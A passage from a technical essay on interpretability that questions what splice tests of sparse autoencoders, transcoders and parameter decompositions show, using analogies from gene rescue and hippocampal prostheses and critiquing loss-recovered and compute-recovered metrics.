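Premises 1 and 2 are measurements. The first is easy to overlook, but if removing the component barely hurts the network's performance, a "reconstruction" that always outputs zero would pass the test. Before trying the human version of each gene, the 2015 yeast team confirmed that losing the yeast gene badly harmed growth. Premise 2 depends on what counts as "almost". If the splice worsens performance by 0.08 nats, that may be small or large depending on what one compares it with.

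Step 4 follows from the first three premises and amounts to output completeness for one component. But premise 3 is false for a class of decompositions, and no splice can establish premise 5.

### Who does the work in an SAE splice

Premise 3 fails for an SAE splice because the original layers still compute the signal $x$, and the SAE only reconstructs it as $\hat{x}$.

The extreme case is an identity map, which outputs its input unchanged. Then $\hat{x} = x$, the error term is zero, and the spliced network is the original network. The identity map therefore gets a perfect score on any measure, even though it doesn't describe anything about the network.

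Requiring the map to have the form of an SAE doesn't help. Any number equals its positive part minus its negative part, so

$$x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

An SAE can therefore reproduce every activation exactly with two directions per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative. For the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma-2-2B, this takes 4,608 directions, a sixteenth as many as Korznikov and colleagues used in their SAEs for the same model. Such an SAE's "learned parts" are just the network's own coordinates. If the activations come from inside an MLP, those coordinates are the neurons that researchers hoped to replace by training SAEs.

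The same trick works in any rotated set of coordinates, so infinitely many dictionaries get the same perfect splice score. To detect this trivial SAE, a researcher has to count its active entries, because the splice score doesn't measure sparsity. Around 2,304 are active at once, compared with an average of 80 to 320 in the trained SAEs.

An SAE splice is more like a feeding experiment than a gene rescue. Yeast without a working ASL gene can't make arginine, but it grows if someone adds arginine to its food. Suppose a researcher purifies arginine from healthy yeast and feeds it to the mutant, which then grows. This suggests that the purification left the arginine intact, but not that the purification equipment can do the ASL enzyme's job. In an SAE splice, the original layers produce the activations, as the healthy yeast produces the arginine, and the SAE corresponds to the purification equipment.

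So an SAE splice tests whether the sparse code keeps the information that later layers use. A code that can use only 64 directions at a time could fail this test, and for some purposes it is the right test. Olah points out that many flaws are acceptable when a researcher only wants to model what a network represents. If the features are understandable and account for the activations, they are a valid description of what the activations contain, even if the network's computation turns out to be hard to follow in those terms.

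Premise 3 does hold for a transcoder, which has to produce the output of an MLP that the researcher has removed. Copying the input would fail, since an MLP's output differs from its input, but copying the MLP itself would reproduce the output exactly if the MLP uses ReLU neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues define their transcoders as wide MLPs with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, so such an MLP already has the required form, apart from the extra width. Here too, only the sparsity requirement rules out the trivial solution.

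Dunefsky and colleagues use an example about surnames to show the benefit of replacing the computation. Suppose a researcher has trained one SAE on the signal before an MLP and another on the signal after it, and finds that on one input a "Polish surnames" feature before the MLP activates a feature after it. The researcher can't tell from the SAEs whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether there are inputs where the Polish feature is active and the later one isn't, because the two features are connected through the original MLP, whose effect changes with the input.

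With transcoders, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to feature $i'$ in a later layer, at the same token, splits into two factors:

$$z_i \times \left(\mathbf{f}_{\text{dec},i}\cdot\mathbf{f}_{\text{enc},i'}\right).$$

The first factor, $z_i$, is how active the earlier feature is on this input. The second compares the direction the earlier feature writes with the direction the later feature reads. It depends only on the learned weights, so the researcher can calculate it once and use it for every input. In one transcoder for the first MLP of GPT-2 small, a similar calculation picked out the word fragments that most strongly activate a feature. The fragments included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the researchers could recognise a surname feature without looking at any example text.

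People want this kind of general statement about computation from a decomposition. But the second factor describes the transcoders, and it also describes the network only if the transcoders work the way the MLPs do, which is premise 5.

### A substitute trained to imitate

Most of the human genes in the 2015 experiment had not been adjusted to suit yeast, and more than half of the genes with clear results failed, so a success was informative. A transcoder, by contrast, is trained to match the MLP's output, so we should expect a close match on text similar to its training data whether or not it has found the MLP's mechanism.

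How much a pass should change our minds depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{same mechanism})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{different mechanism})}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that decompositions with the right mechanism pass 95 per cent of the time. If those with a wrong mechanism pass 5 per cent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the right mechanism by 19. If training is so effective that wrong mechanisms pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.06 and so provides very little evidence.

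Geneticists weaken their evidence in the same way when they alter the substitute so that it passes the test. The human proteasome part β2 worked in yeast only after researchers searched for an altered version that would. Its success showed that changing one amino acid was enough to make the human protein work in yeast, but the ordinary version still doesn't.

The test still has value when the replacement is trained to imitate the original, because the training can fail. For example, Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model for an 18-layer network matched the original's top prediction on only half of the test prompts. When a sparse imitation does succeed, we learn that the component's behaviour has a sparse description, which wasn't guaranteed.

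How closely the training objective resembles the test also matters. Standard transcoder training matches activations, while a splice measures the network's predictions. The Qwen and Gemma examples showed that success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. If researchers instead train a decomposition on the network's final output, the splice score largely measures how well the training went.

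Bushnaq and colleagues had to deal with this when they compared their parameter decomposition with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs of their small transformer. With each method trained in its usual way, the parameter decomposition raised the loss less at any given level of sparsity. However, they had trained it on the network's output and the transcoders on each layer's activations, which they concede was arguably unfair to the transcoders. When they trained and evaluated the methods on a range of matched objectives, the parameter decomposition no longer had a clear lead. Only the transcoders overfitted to the objective used in training. A splice is therefore more informative when it measures something that the training didn't directly optimise.

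### A memory prosthesis for rats

A substitute may do all of a component's work in a different way. Neuroscientists have deliberately built such substitutes. Theodore Berger and colleagues, for example, have spent years developing a prosthesis for the hippocampus, a part of the brain that mammals need to form new memories. Signals there pass from a region called the dentate gyrus to one called CA3, and then to CA1. If CA3 is damaged, CA1 no longer receives the signals it needs. *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* describes the aim as restoring the damaged region's output signals and sending them on to the next region.

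*Nonlinear dynamical model based control of in vitro hippocampal output* (Hsiao, Song and Berger, 2013) describes a version for hippocampal tissue outside the animal. One model predicts how CA1 should respond to activity in the dentate gyrus, leaving out CA3. A second model, of CA1 itself, is then run in reverse to calculate the electrical stimulation that would produce this response. Like a transcoder, the first model takes a signal from before the missing part and predicts the effect the part would have had.

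The models used in living animals work on spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. According to *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a review of the field, they rest on Volterra kernels, a general-purpose way to describe how an output depends on the history of its inputs. In simplified form, the drive on an output neuron at time $t$ is

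$$u(t) = k_0 + \sum_{i,\tau} k_i(\tau)\,x_i(t-\tau) + \sum_{i,j,\tau,\tau'} k_{ij}(\tau,\tau')\,x_i(t-\tau)\,x_j(t-\tau'),$$

where $x_i$ is 1 at moments when input neuron $i$ fires and 0 otherwise. The first sum gives the effect of each past spike on its own, and the second gives the extra effect of pairs of spikes. The output neuron fires when the drive crosses a threshold. (The full models add noise and feedback.) Researchers choose the kernels $k$ to fit recorded spikes. With enough terms, such an equation can approximate a very wide range of relations between inputs and outputs, whatever circuit produces them.

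The group tested the approach with a memory task that *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* describes in detail. A rat presses one of two levers, waits 1 to 30 seconds while poking its nose into a sensor on the opposite wall, and must then press the other lever. Accuracy normally falls as the wait gets longer. Berger and colleagues used a drug to block signalling in the rats' hippocampus during this task, then stimulated the output region with patterns derived from their model. The stimulation restored much of the lost performance, and in undrugged rats it could raise performance above normal. Patterns derived from one rat could also improve another's memory.

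The researchers also had a good control, random stimulation of the same strength and frequency. In later work with human patients, model-derived patterns did significantly better than this control. It serves the same purpose as the disabled gene or the random dictionary, so the result shows that the content of the pattern matters. It doesn't show how a healthy hippocampus produces that pattern. Stimulating through a few electrodes is far cruder than overwriting an activation vector, but even a perfect prosthesis built from fitted kernels would contain no description of the cells and synapses it replaced.

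Philosophers of science call a model of this kind a "phenomenal model". Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, use Carl Craver and David Kaplan's definition, in which such a model describes a mechanism's inputs, outputs and modulators "without describing its relevant internal causal structure". Phenomenal models can explain some things. If a balloon pops when heated with a hair dryer, the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, helps explain why. But the law doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact in mathematical form. Explaining it requires mentioning molecules. Similarly, the kernel model may explain why a CA1 neuron fired just now (certain CA3 neurons had fired shortly before), but not how the tissue turns one pattern into the other.

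Although researchers can inspect every feature in a transcoder, those features may have no counterpart in the network. Siegel and Craver discuss a similar example, in which researchers model memory retrieval with a small artificial neural network whose workings are fully visible. If its components bear no relation to the parts, activities or organisation of the real brain mechanism, they still count it as a phenomenal model. If it captures at least the organisation of the real mechanism, they count it as a genuine though incomplete explanation. Their judgement depends on whether the parts of the model correspond to parts of the system, which a splice doesn't test.

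### Sparsity and simplicity need their own tests

Premise 5 requires sparse, simple parts in order to exclude black boxes, but sparsity alone can't exclude them. Making the hippocampal models sparse cut their free parameters by about a factor of ten without reducing accuracy, but the models were still black boxes.

The usual argument for sparsity is Occam's razor, which is a sensible way to choose between summaries of behaviour, but a trained network need not work in the way that is shortest to describe. Bushnaq and colleagues use the razor to argue that, of two decompositions that capture the same performance, the one with fewer objects is preferable, provided the objects are similarly complex. When a cross-layer transcoder collapses a chain of layers into one feature, the explanation becomes shorter, but it also becomes less accurate if the network really used the chain.

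Researchers also need to require sparsity and simplicity, because otherwise a trivial decomposition would pass. Bushnaq and colleagues note that one could call the whole network "one big parameter component" and declare the decomposition complete. They therefore set four separate aims, and a decomposition can do well on some and badly on others. The pieces should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should matter on any given input, the network should tolerate the removal of any combination of the remaining pieces, and each piece should be as simple as possible.

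A decomposition can use few pieces at a time and still combine several circuits in each piece. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss a toy network that contains 64 small circuits, only one of which is active at a time. The circuits fall into eight groups, and the weights of all the circuits in a group can add up to a single rank-one matrix. A decomposition into eight pieces therefore reproduces the network as well as one into 64 and has no more pieces active at once, but each of its pieces combines eight circuits. The researchers saw signs of the same problem in some of their real decompositions, where a single piece seemed to contribute to two unrelated computations, depending on whether its input was strongly positive or strongly negative. To discourage this, they added a penalty on each piece that rises slightly faster than the piece's frequency of use.

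Comparing methods is also complicated because "one active part" means different things in different methods. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, while a rank-one piece belongs to one weight matrix, and each MLP in the small transformer has two such matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compared the methods using three counts: active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed MLP output, and total active parameters. In their comparison with standard training, the parameter decomposition did better on all three.

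A splice also can't show whether people can understand the parts. To test this, Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE for the same layer of Pythia-410M, then read the text that most strongly activated each feature without knowing which method the feature came from. They found a clear pattern for 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

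Olah regards a failure of simplicity as less serious than a failure of faithfulness. A needlessly complicated decomposition makes the network harder to understand, but what researchers learn from it is still true, whereas an unfaithful decomposition can be wrong even if it is easy to understand.

### Complete for which question?

*The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations* (Baetu, 2015) reviews philosophers' accounts of what makes a mechanistic explanation complete. On these accounts, a satisfactory explanation includes all the relevant parts of the mechanism, along with their activities, properties and organisation. It should also have "productive continuity", which means roughly that each stage leads to the next without gaps. Baetu objects that these accounts don't specify how to show that an explanation meets the standard.

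Baetu's own proposal is much like a replacement test. The scientist turns the explanation into a mathematical model whose parts have the described properties and organisation, and simulates it. If the simulation produces the phenomenon, then the parts described can form a mechanism that produces it. This is useful because a simulation would expose a missing step that a verbal explanation can hide.

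A successful simulation shows that the parts are sufficient, but the real system might still do the job differently. The result is stronger evidence if the numbers in the model come from separate measurements of the parts than if the scientist tuned them until the phenomenon appeared. A replacement model has the advantage that researchers can run it on any text, but the disadvantage that training has tuned all of its numbers.

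Craver and Kaplan ask how much an explanation can leave out and still be complete. Critics had accused philosophers like them of believing that more detail always makes an explanation better, a view that would make every ordinary scientific explanation defective. They reply that only relevant details count, and that which details are relevant depends on the contrast in the question being answered, "why this rather than that?"

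The same point applies to language models. Suppose a network continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Someone may ask why it produced "Paris" rather than "Lyon", or why "Paris" rather than "the". A complete answer to the first question has to include whatever distinguishes the two cities in the network. An answer to the second may need only the parts that detect that a place name should come next. The same decomposition could therefore contain everything needed to answer one question but not the other. An average loss over many kinds of text doesn't correspond to any single contrast, so it can't show which questions a decomposition answers completely.

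A complete explanation in this sense can omit a great deal. Krickel, de Bruin and Douw, in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, discuss a study that linked cognitive decline in Alzheimer's patients to a loss of connectedness in brain regions that are normally among the best connected. They argue that listing every connection in every patient's brain would add nothing relevant, because the pattern the patients share is what matters. By the same reasoning, a decomposition that omits part of a network's computation might still completely explain a particular behaviour if the omitted part makes no difference to that behaviour.

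Many of these philosophers decide what is relevant using a rule of Craver's called mutual manipulability. A part of a system belongs to the mechanism for the system's behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour, and changing the behaviour (usually by changing the system's inputs) changes the part.

Learned features fit the rule awkwardly, because a transcoder feature isn't literally a part of the original MLP. Bushnaq and colleagues give this mismatch as a reason for decomposing the weights instead. Their pieces do at least sum to the original weights, although there are endlessly many ways to split a matrix like this. The condition about changing the part is a problem for every method, because a splice puts all the parts in at once. To find out whether a particular feature belongs to the network's mechanism, a researcher has to change that feature alone and see whether the original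 network responds to the corresponding change as the decomposition predicts.

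## Loss recovered and the choice of baseline

Whether a splice has raised the loss by a little or a lot depends on how much damage a bad reconstruction could have done. Researchers therefore usually report loss recovered, a score that places the spliced network's loss on a scale between the loss of the intact network and the loss of a network from which they have deleted the signal. The score depends on the deletion method as well as the decomposition, so changing the method alone can turn an excellent score into a mediocre one.

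### A scale with two ends

The formula is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

The denominator is the increase in loss caused by the ablation, and the numerator is the part of that increase that the reconstruction removes. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this formula with zero ablation. A score of 1 means the spliced network has the same loss as the original, 0 means the reconstruction is no better than a vector of zeros, and a negative score means it is worse.

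Suppose a network has a loss of 2 nats. The loss rises to 13 when a researcher sets the residual stream to zero halfway through, and it is 3 with an SAE's reconstruction in the same place. Then

$$\frac{13-3}{13-2} = \frac{10}{11} \approx 0.91.$$

The spliced network is a far worse language model than the original, although its score of 91 per cent suggests that the SAE has captured nearly everything. The original's loss of 2 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 13.5 per cent for the correct token, and the spliced network's loss of 3 corresponds to 5 per cent. The score is high because the baseline loss of 13 is so bad. Guessing uniformly over a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, so a network with no information about language would score 20 per cent.

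Rescue experiments have a more natural baseline, because growth can't fall below zero. Yeast that can't make arginine, for example, doesn't grow without it. Loss has no maximum, and a network that confidently predicts the wrong tokens has a higher loss than one that gives every token equal probability.

*Causal scrubbing* tested hypotheses about how a network works by swapping activations between inputs. It graded them by the percentage of loss recovered in 2022, before the score was used with SAEs. The baseline was the loss after shuffling the network's outputs relative to the correct answers. This is higher than the loss of a well-calibrated guess made with no information, because the shuffled outputs are still confident. The method's developers warned that the percentage could exceed 100 or fall below zero and was "not very meaningful as a fraction". They treated it as an aid to comparing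 losses.

One of their test cases shows why the warning was needed. A small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced had a loss of 0.0003, or 4.30 when its outputs were shuffled. When the network was altered to test the most detailed hypothesis about its workings, its loss was 1.22, which gives a score of 72 per cent. But 26 per cent of the strings were balanced, so always answering "26 per cent likely to be balanced" would give a loss of 0.57 and a score of 87 per cent. The score of 72 per cent doesn't reveal that the altered network did worse than this constant answer. The hypothesis may have been better than the comparison suggests, since the altered network was overconfident and rescaling its predictions would probably have lowered its loss.

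In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the score to SAEs trained on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using zero ablation as the baseline. An SAE with 4,096 features recovered 79 per cent of the loss reduction that the MLP provides, and one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5 per cent. They gave these figures as a partial answer to the question they were "least able to answer", which was how much of the MLP their features explain. They worried mainly that features have a long tail, so that each further gain in the score takes more features than the last. If so, the missing 5.5 per cent could involve more of the network's features than the 94.5 per cent recovered. They also doubted that every learned feature was interpretable, so some of the recovered loss may have come from features that nobody understood.

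### Replacing the signal with its average

An obvious alternative to zeros is the signal's average over a large body of text. Mean ablation removes everything that distinguishes one input from another but leaves whatever is constant, so it usually does less damage. Suppose that it gives the network in the example above a loss of 6 instead of 13. The score for the same SAE falls to

$$\frac{6-3}{6-2} = 0.75.$$

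If the mean-ablated loss were 4, the score would be 50 per cent, and if it were 3, the SAE would have recovered nothing.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, consider the mean the better-justified baseline. They argue from the limiting case of an SAE with no active features, which can only output a constant. The constant that minimises its squared error is the mean. This output contains no information about any particular input, so a sensible score would be zero, as it is with the mean baseline. On the zero-ablation scale in the example, the same output would score $(13-6)/(13-2)$, or 64 per cent. Outputting the average activation for every input would therefore be enough to achieve more than two thirds of the SAE's 91 per cent.

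For a given network, site and set of test texts, converting between the two scores is simple:

$$1 - s_{\text{mean}} = (1 - s_{\text{zero}})\times\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

In the example, the shortfall grows by a factor of 11/4, from one eleventh to a quarter. The factor is the same for every SAE at that site, so changing the baseline can't change how the SAEs rank.

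*Causal scrubbing* objects to both baselines because they can give the rest of the network an input unlike any it normally receives. If a component's activations lie around a ring, for instance, their mean lies in the empty middle. The later layers' response to such an input is largely accidental. If a network that estimates some quantity happens to give higher estimates when one component is set to its mean, mean ablation will improve its performance on data where it tends to estimate too low. On data where it tends to estimate too high, the same ablation will make the component look important, though the component may have no real role in either case.

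Ablation can also trigger a backup. Suppose a network trained with random parts switched off has learned to use component B whenever component A outputs zero. Zeroing A then barely changes the loss, even though the network normally relies on A. For this reason, *Causal scrubbing* prefers resampling ablation, which gives a component the activation it had on another, randomly chosen input. A's output is then wrong rather than zero, so the backup doesn't start and performance drops.

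The choice of baseline can change loss recovered substantially. When backup components compensate for an ablation, the denominator, which is the gap between the ablated and original losses, shrinks, and a small reconstruction error becomes a large share of it. A harsh ablation widens the gap and makes the same error look smaller. None of the three baselines is neutral, so a percentage means little unless the researcher also reports the ablated and original losses. Readers can then calculate how many nats the splice added to the loss.

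### Why the residual stream scores so well

The distortion is worst for the residual stream, where zero ablation is most destructive. Zeroing an MLP's output removes only one term from the running total, so the earlier terms still reach the later layers. When the residual stream is zeroed, the whole total is lost, including the token's own vector, and the later layers have no other way to recover it at that position.

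Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured the difference in Gemma-7B, an open Google model whose original loss in their tests was 2.543. The first two columns of numbers below give their results for layer 13. The last two give the scores of hypothetical SAEs whose reconstructions raise the loss by 0.01 and 0.04 nats.

| Site in layer 13 | Loss after zero ablation | Increase | Score if the splice costs 0.01 | Score if the splice costs 0.04 |
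|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 2.557 | 0.014 | 29% | −186% |
| MLP output | 2.588 | 0.045 | 78% | 12% |
| Residual stream | 30.359 | 27.816 | 99.96% | 99.86% |

The same harm to the network's predictions can greatly reduce loss recovered at one site and barely change it at another. At the residual stream, an SAE could raise the loss by 2 nats, nearly doubling it, and still score 93 per cent. Comparing an attention SAE with a residual-stream SAE by loss recovered is therefore meaningless, even within the same layer of the same model.

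Loss recovered is also unreliable for comparing layers. Zeroing the MLP output raises the loss by 0.045 nats in layer 13 of Gemma-7B but by 23.6 nats in layer 27, the last layer. An MLP score of 90 per cent would therefore mean that splicing in the replacement raises the loss by less than 0.005 nats in layer 13 and by 2.4 nats in layer 27.

With nothing left in the residual stream after layer 27, the network gives every token the same probability. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the loss should be about 12.45 nats, and the measured loss was 12.453. At the three earlier layers that Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested, the loss was higher, between 16 and 30 nats, because the remaining layers turn the damaged signal into confident wrong predictions. A high score at those layers means only that the SAE did better than a baseline that is worse than uniform guessing.

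### Keeping the zero baseline, or dropping the scale

Researchers who still use zero ablation do so to let readers compare their results with earlier ones, starting with those of Bricken and colleagues, and don't usually claim that it is the best baseline. Zero ablation is also easier to specify than mean ablation, because a mean depends on the text the researcher averages over.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues give a stronger defence, based on the conversion between baselines. They tested whether a new kind of SAE reconstructs better than the standard kind with the same number of active features. Since they compared SAEs at the same site, using the mean baseline would only have relabelled the vertical axes of their graphs. This is a good defence of a comparison between methods, but it doesn't justify reading 98 per cent as the share of a layer that an SAE explains. A claim of completeness depends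 on a reading like that.

They suggest that the plain increase in loss may be more informative because it allows comparisons between different sites in one network, and the team adopted it in later work. Delisle and Tan also report the effect of splicing this way. An increase of 0.1 nats, for example, always lowers the mean probability of the correct token by about 9.5 per cent of its original value, which readers couldn't work out from a percentage of loss recovered.

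Raw increases in loss have the opposite weakness, since they don't show how much the loss would rise if the activations were ablated. An SAE for the attention output in layer 13 of Gemma-7B would raise the loss by only 0.014 nats even if it always produced zeros. Raw increases are also hard to compare between models, which may divide text into different tokens and so spread their loss over a different number of predictions. A useful report gives both the increase, which measures how much the predictions worsened, and the ablated loss, which shows whether a trivial reconstruction would have done as well.

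### Scores near the ceiling

On the usual scale, recent SAEs have little room left for improvement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) compares SAEs trained on different amounts of data. In one set of runs with randomly selected data, loss recovered was 0.945 after 5 million training tokens and 0.961 after both 25 million and 50 million. An SAE trained on 500 million tokens also reached 0.961.

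Other properties kept changing between 25 million and 500 million tokens. The average number of active features fell from 331 to 268, and the automatic interpretability score, which rates how well a language model can explain the features, rose from 0.717 to 0.783. Loss recovered stayed the same to three decimal places. Keeping it constant may be a real achievement, since a sparser code had to carry the same information. But someone who looked only at loss recovered would conclude that the twentyfold increase in data had no effect.

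Some scores reach or exceed full recovery. *C$^{2}$R* (2026), which tests a way to make SAE features more consistent across inputs, reports full recovery for all but one of the SAE types it covers. In that work, a score of 1 or more means the spliced network's loss is no higher than the original's.

A score above 1 can come from error in the reconstruction rather than from the removal of noise. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found this when one of their SAEs scored above 1 at the attention output in layer 27 of Gemma-7B. Their text differed from the text on which Google had trained the model, and on their text this attention output was slightly harmful, so replacing it with its mean lowered the loss. A perfect copy of the output would have scored exactly 1, and the SAE scored higher because its copy was inaccurate.

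### Measuring the loss in training compute

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, objected that zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor account of the network's behaviour can score highly. They proposed instead measuring the computation needed to train a language model as good as the spliced one, as a fraction of the computation used to train the original.

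They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the network, using 40 billion tokens. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE scored 98.2 per cent by the zero-ablation measure.

The two numbers describe the same splice and don't conflict. Suppose that zeroing the stream raised GPT-4's loss by 10 nats. The missing 1.8 per cent would then be only 0.18 nats. But most of the fall in a language model's loss comes early in training, as it learns such things as which words are common and how to form a grammatical sentence. Later improvements are small and take much more compute. If the last nine tenths of the compute lowered the loss by 0.18 nats, splicing in an SAE that raises it by 0.18 nats returns the loss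 to where it was after the first tenth.

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues used a slightly different version of the measure for their parameter decomposition of a transformer with 67 million parameters. They found the point in the transformer's own training at which it had the same loss as the spliced network, and reported the share of the training compute used by then, which they call "pretraining compute recovered". This version may give somewhat higher figures than Gao and colleagues' because most training runs reduce the size of their updates towards the end, which lowers the loss. A half-trained network is therefore usually worse than one whose developers planned to use only half the compute.

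The table gives their results with the remainder left out. The last column is calculated from an assumed ablated loss of 10 nats, slightly better than uniform guessing for this vocabulary.

| Pieces used | Loss | Compute recovered | Loss recovered, assuming an ablated loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| Less important pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% | 98.2% |
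| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% | 96.8% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% | 96.7% |
| Each piece scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% | 96.2% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% | 95.7% |

(The importance of a piece is an estimate between 0 and 1, made separately for each input, of how much the network needs it.)

The last row implies that an explanation could score about 96 per cent on the loss-recovered scale while missing everything the network learned in the last 92 per cent of its training. The original network's loss was 3.02 when it was 8 per cent of the way through training, so that unfinished network would get this score if we treated it as a reconstruction of the finished one.

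Compute recovered also falls much faster when the loss is close to the original network's. Replacing the original network with the one with all pieces raises the loss by about 0.01 nats and lowers compute recovered by 18 percentage points. Increasing the loss from 2.99 to 3.02 is three times as large a change, but lowers compute recovered by only 1.4 points. (The published losses are rounded, so the first difference could be nearly twice as large, or much smaller.) Compute recovered is therefore good at distinguishing between nearly perfect decompositions, where loss recovered is weakest, but it changes little among poor ones.

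A decomposition's score also depends on how much of it the test keeps. Keeping all the pieces recovers 82 per cent of the loss. Keeping only the important pieces, which is the better test of the explanation, recovers between 8 and 12 per cent. Randomly weakening the other pieces instead of removing them gives a better result, probably because much of the supposedly unimportant material stays in place.

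### What compute recovered needs

To calculate compute recovered, a researcher needs something besides the spliced network: either the original training curve, measured on comparable text, or a family of smaller models from which to estimate how loss depends on compute. Companies that release a model often release neither. The measure also works poorly for models further trained as chat assistants, because their loss on ordinary text may not correspond to any point in pretraining.

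This helps explain why the measure is rare. In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues knew of only one other published figure for a decomposition, the 10 per cent for GPT-4. They consider their own result favourable by comparison because they recovered between 8 and 27 per cent after decomposing every layer of their network, while Gao and colleagues replaced the signal at a single layer.

But they add that such a comparison assumes the two networks made similarly efficient use of their training compute. A simple model shows how much this matters. Loss often falls roughly as a power of compute $C$, towards a floor $E$ that no amount of training would remove:

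$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

Let $R$ be the part of the trained network's loss that lies above the floor. If a splice raises the loss by $\Delta$, the share of compute recovered is

$$f = \left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{R}\right)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and a splice raises the loss by 0.1 nats. If the network is 1 nat above its floor, the splice recovers 39 per cent of the compute. If longer training has brought the network to within 0.5 nats of its floor, the same splice recovers only 16 per cent, because small improvements in loss take much more compute near the floor. Neither percentage gives any information about the quality of the decomposition beyond the 0.1-nat increase itself.

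GPT-4 and a four-layer research model differ in size, data and training budget, and probably in this respect too. Comparing 10 per cent with 8 to 27 per cent is therefore weak evidence about which method is better. The measure is more reliable for comparing several decompositions of one network, as in the rows of the table.

Compute recovered doesn't solve the problem of sites that have little effect on the loss, either. Zeroing an attention output that contributes 0.014 nats might leave most of the compute "recovered" with no reconstruction. A researcher can deal with this by also calculating compute recovered for the ablated network and measuring how much the reconstruction improves on it.

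### From one layer to the whole network

The GPT-4 result is for one splice at one depth. Results of this kind can't be added up to estimate how well a decomposition of the whole network would do.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of the four MLPs in their small transformer, with the rest of the network intact each time. Splicing in one transcoder raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 nats on average, depending on how many features could be active. Splicing in all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99 nats, compared with 0.52 to 0.76 if the separate increases are added up. At the upper end, the errors therefore raised the loss more in combination than the sum of their separate effects.

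One cause is the distorted input that later transcoders receive in a joint replacement. Another is that networks often contain spare capacity. Suppose that two layers can each do the same job, so that removing either raises the loss by 0.02 nats and removing both raises it by 2 nats. A worthless reconstruction of either layer would raise the loss by only 0.02 nats in a single-layer test, because the other layer would still do the job. Replacing both layers with worthless reconstructions would raise it by 2 nats, and the single-layer tests would not reveal this.

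Percentages make the difficulty worse, because each test has its own denominator. In the example with two layers, replacing either layer alone with its reconstruction raises the loss by 0.01 nats and scores 50 per cent loss recovered. If replacing both raises the loss by 0.02 nats in total, the score is 99 per cent, so the same reconstructions look mediocre when tested separately and excellent when tested together.

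Even the ranking of methods can depend on how many layers are replaced. In the same experiments, the parameter decomposition raised the loss by about 0.32 to 0.42 nats whether it replaced one MLP or all four. It did worse than the separately trained transcoders when one MLP was replaced, but better when all of them were. A researcher who wanted a full account of the network and compared only single-layer scores would have chosen the wrong method. Similarly, the 10 per cent figure for GPT-4 doesn't show how much of its performance would survive if SAEs replaced the signal at every layer.

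## Behaviour that average loss does not show

Loss recovered and compute recovered both depend on the network's average loss over a sample of text. That average can stay almost the same even when the network completely loses an ability, so a good score on either measure does not show that the decomposition preserves every ability.

### An ability that one token in 10,000 needs

Suppose a network has an ability that matters for only one token in 10,000, such as recalling the capitals of small countries. A researcher splices in an SAE that has no features for it, and the ability disappears. Each time the text calls for it, the loss rises by 5 nats, which means that the probability of the correct token falls to less than 1 per cent of its earlier value (from 90 to 0.6 per cent, say). The average loss rises by only

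$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times 5 = 0.0005 \text{ nats}.$$

Losing the ability raises average loss by 0.0005 nats. The smallest increase that Delisle and Tan measured from splicing was 0.080 nats, which is 160 times as large. If the ablated loss is 10 nats above the original, losing the ability lowers loss recovered by 0.005 percentage points.

An average loss increase of 0.080 nats could mean that every prediction got slightly worse, or that the network lost 160 abilities of this kind and kept everything else intact.

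The test text may contain no cases that require the ability. Delisle and Tan used about 18,000 predictions per model, which is enough to estimate average loss. But a sample of that size would contain fewer than two uses of the ability on average, and about one sample in six would contain none.

If the text includes some uses of the ability, a researcher can find them by listing the loss increase at every position and reading the worst cases, where an increase of 5 nats would stand out. Otherwise, someone has to suspect that the ability is at risk and write a test for it.

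### What KL divergence and top-token agreement add

Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Before the last word of "She ordered a glass of wine", the original network might give "wine" 50 per cent, "water" 40 per cent and "milk" 10 per cent, while the spliced network gives them 50, 10 and 40 per cent. The loss is 0.69 nats for both networks, although their probabilities for "water" and "milk" differ considerably.

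KL divergence detects the disagreement because it covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. With $p$ for the original network's probabilities and $q$ for the spliced network's,

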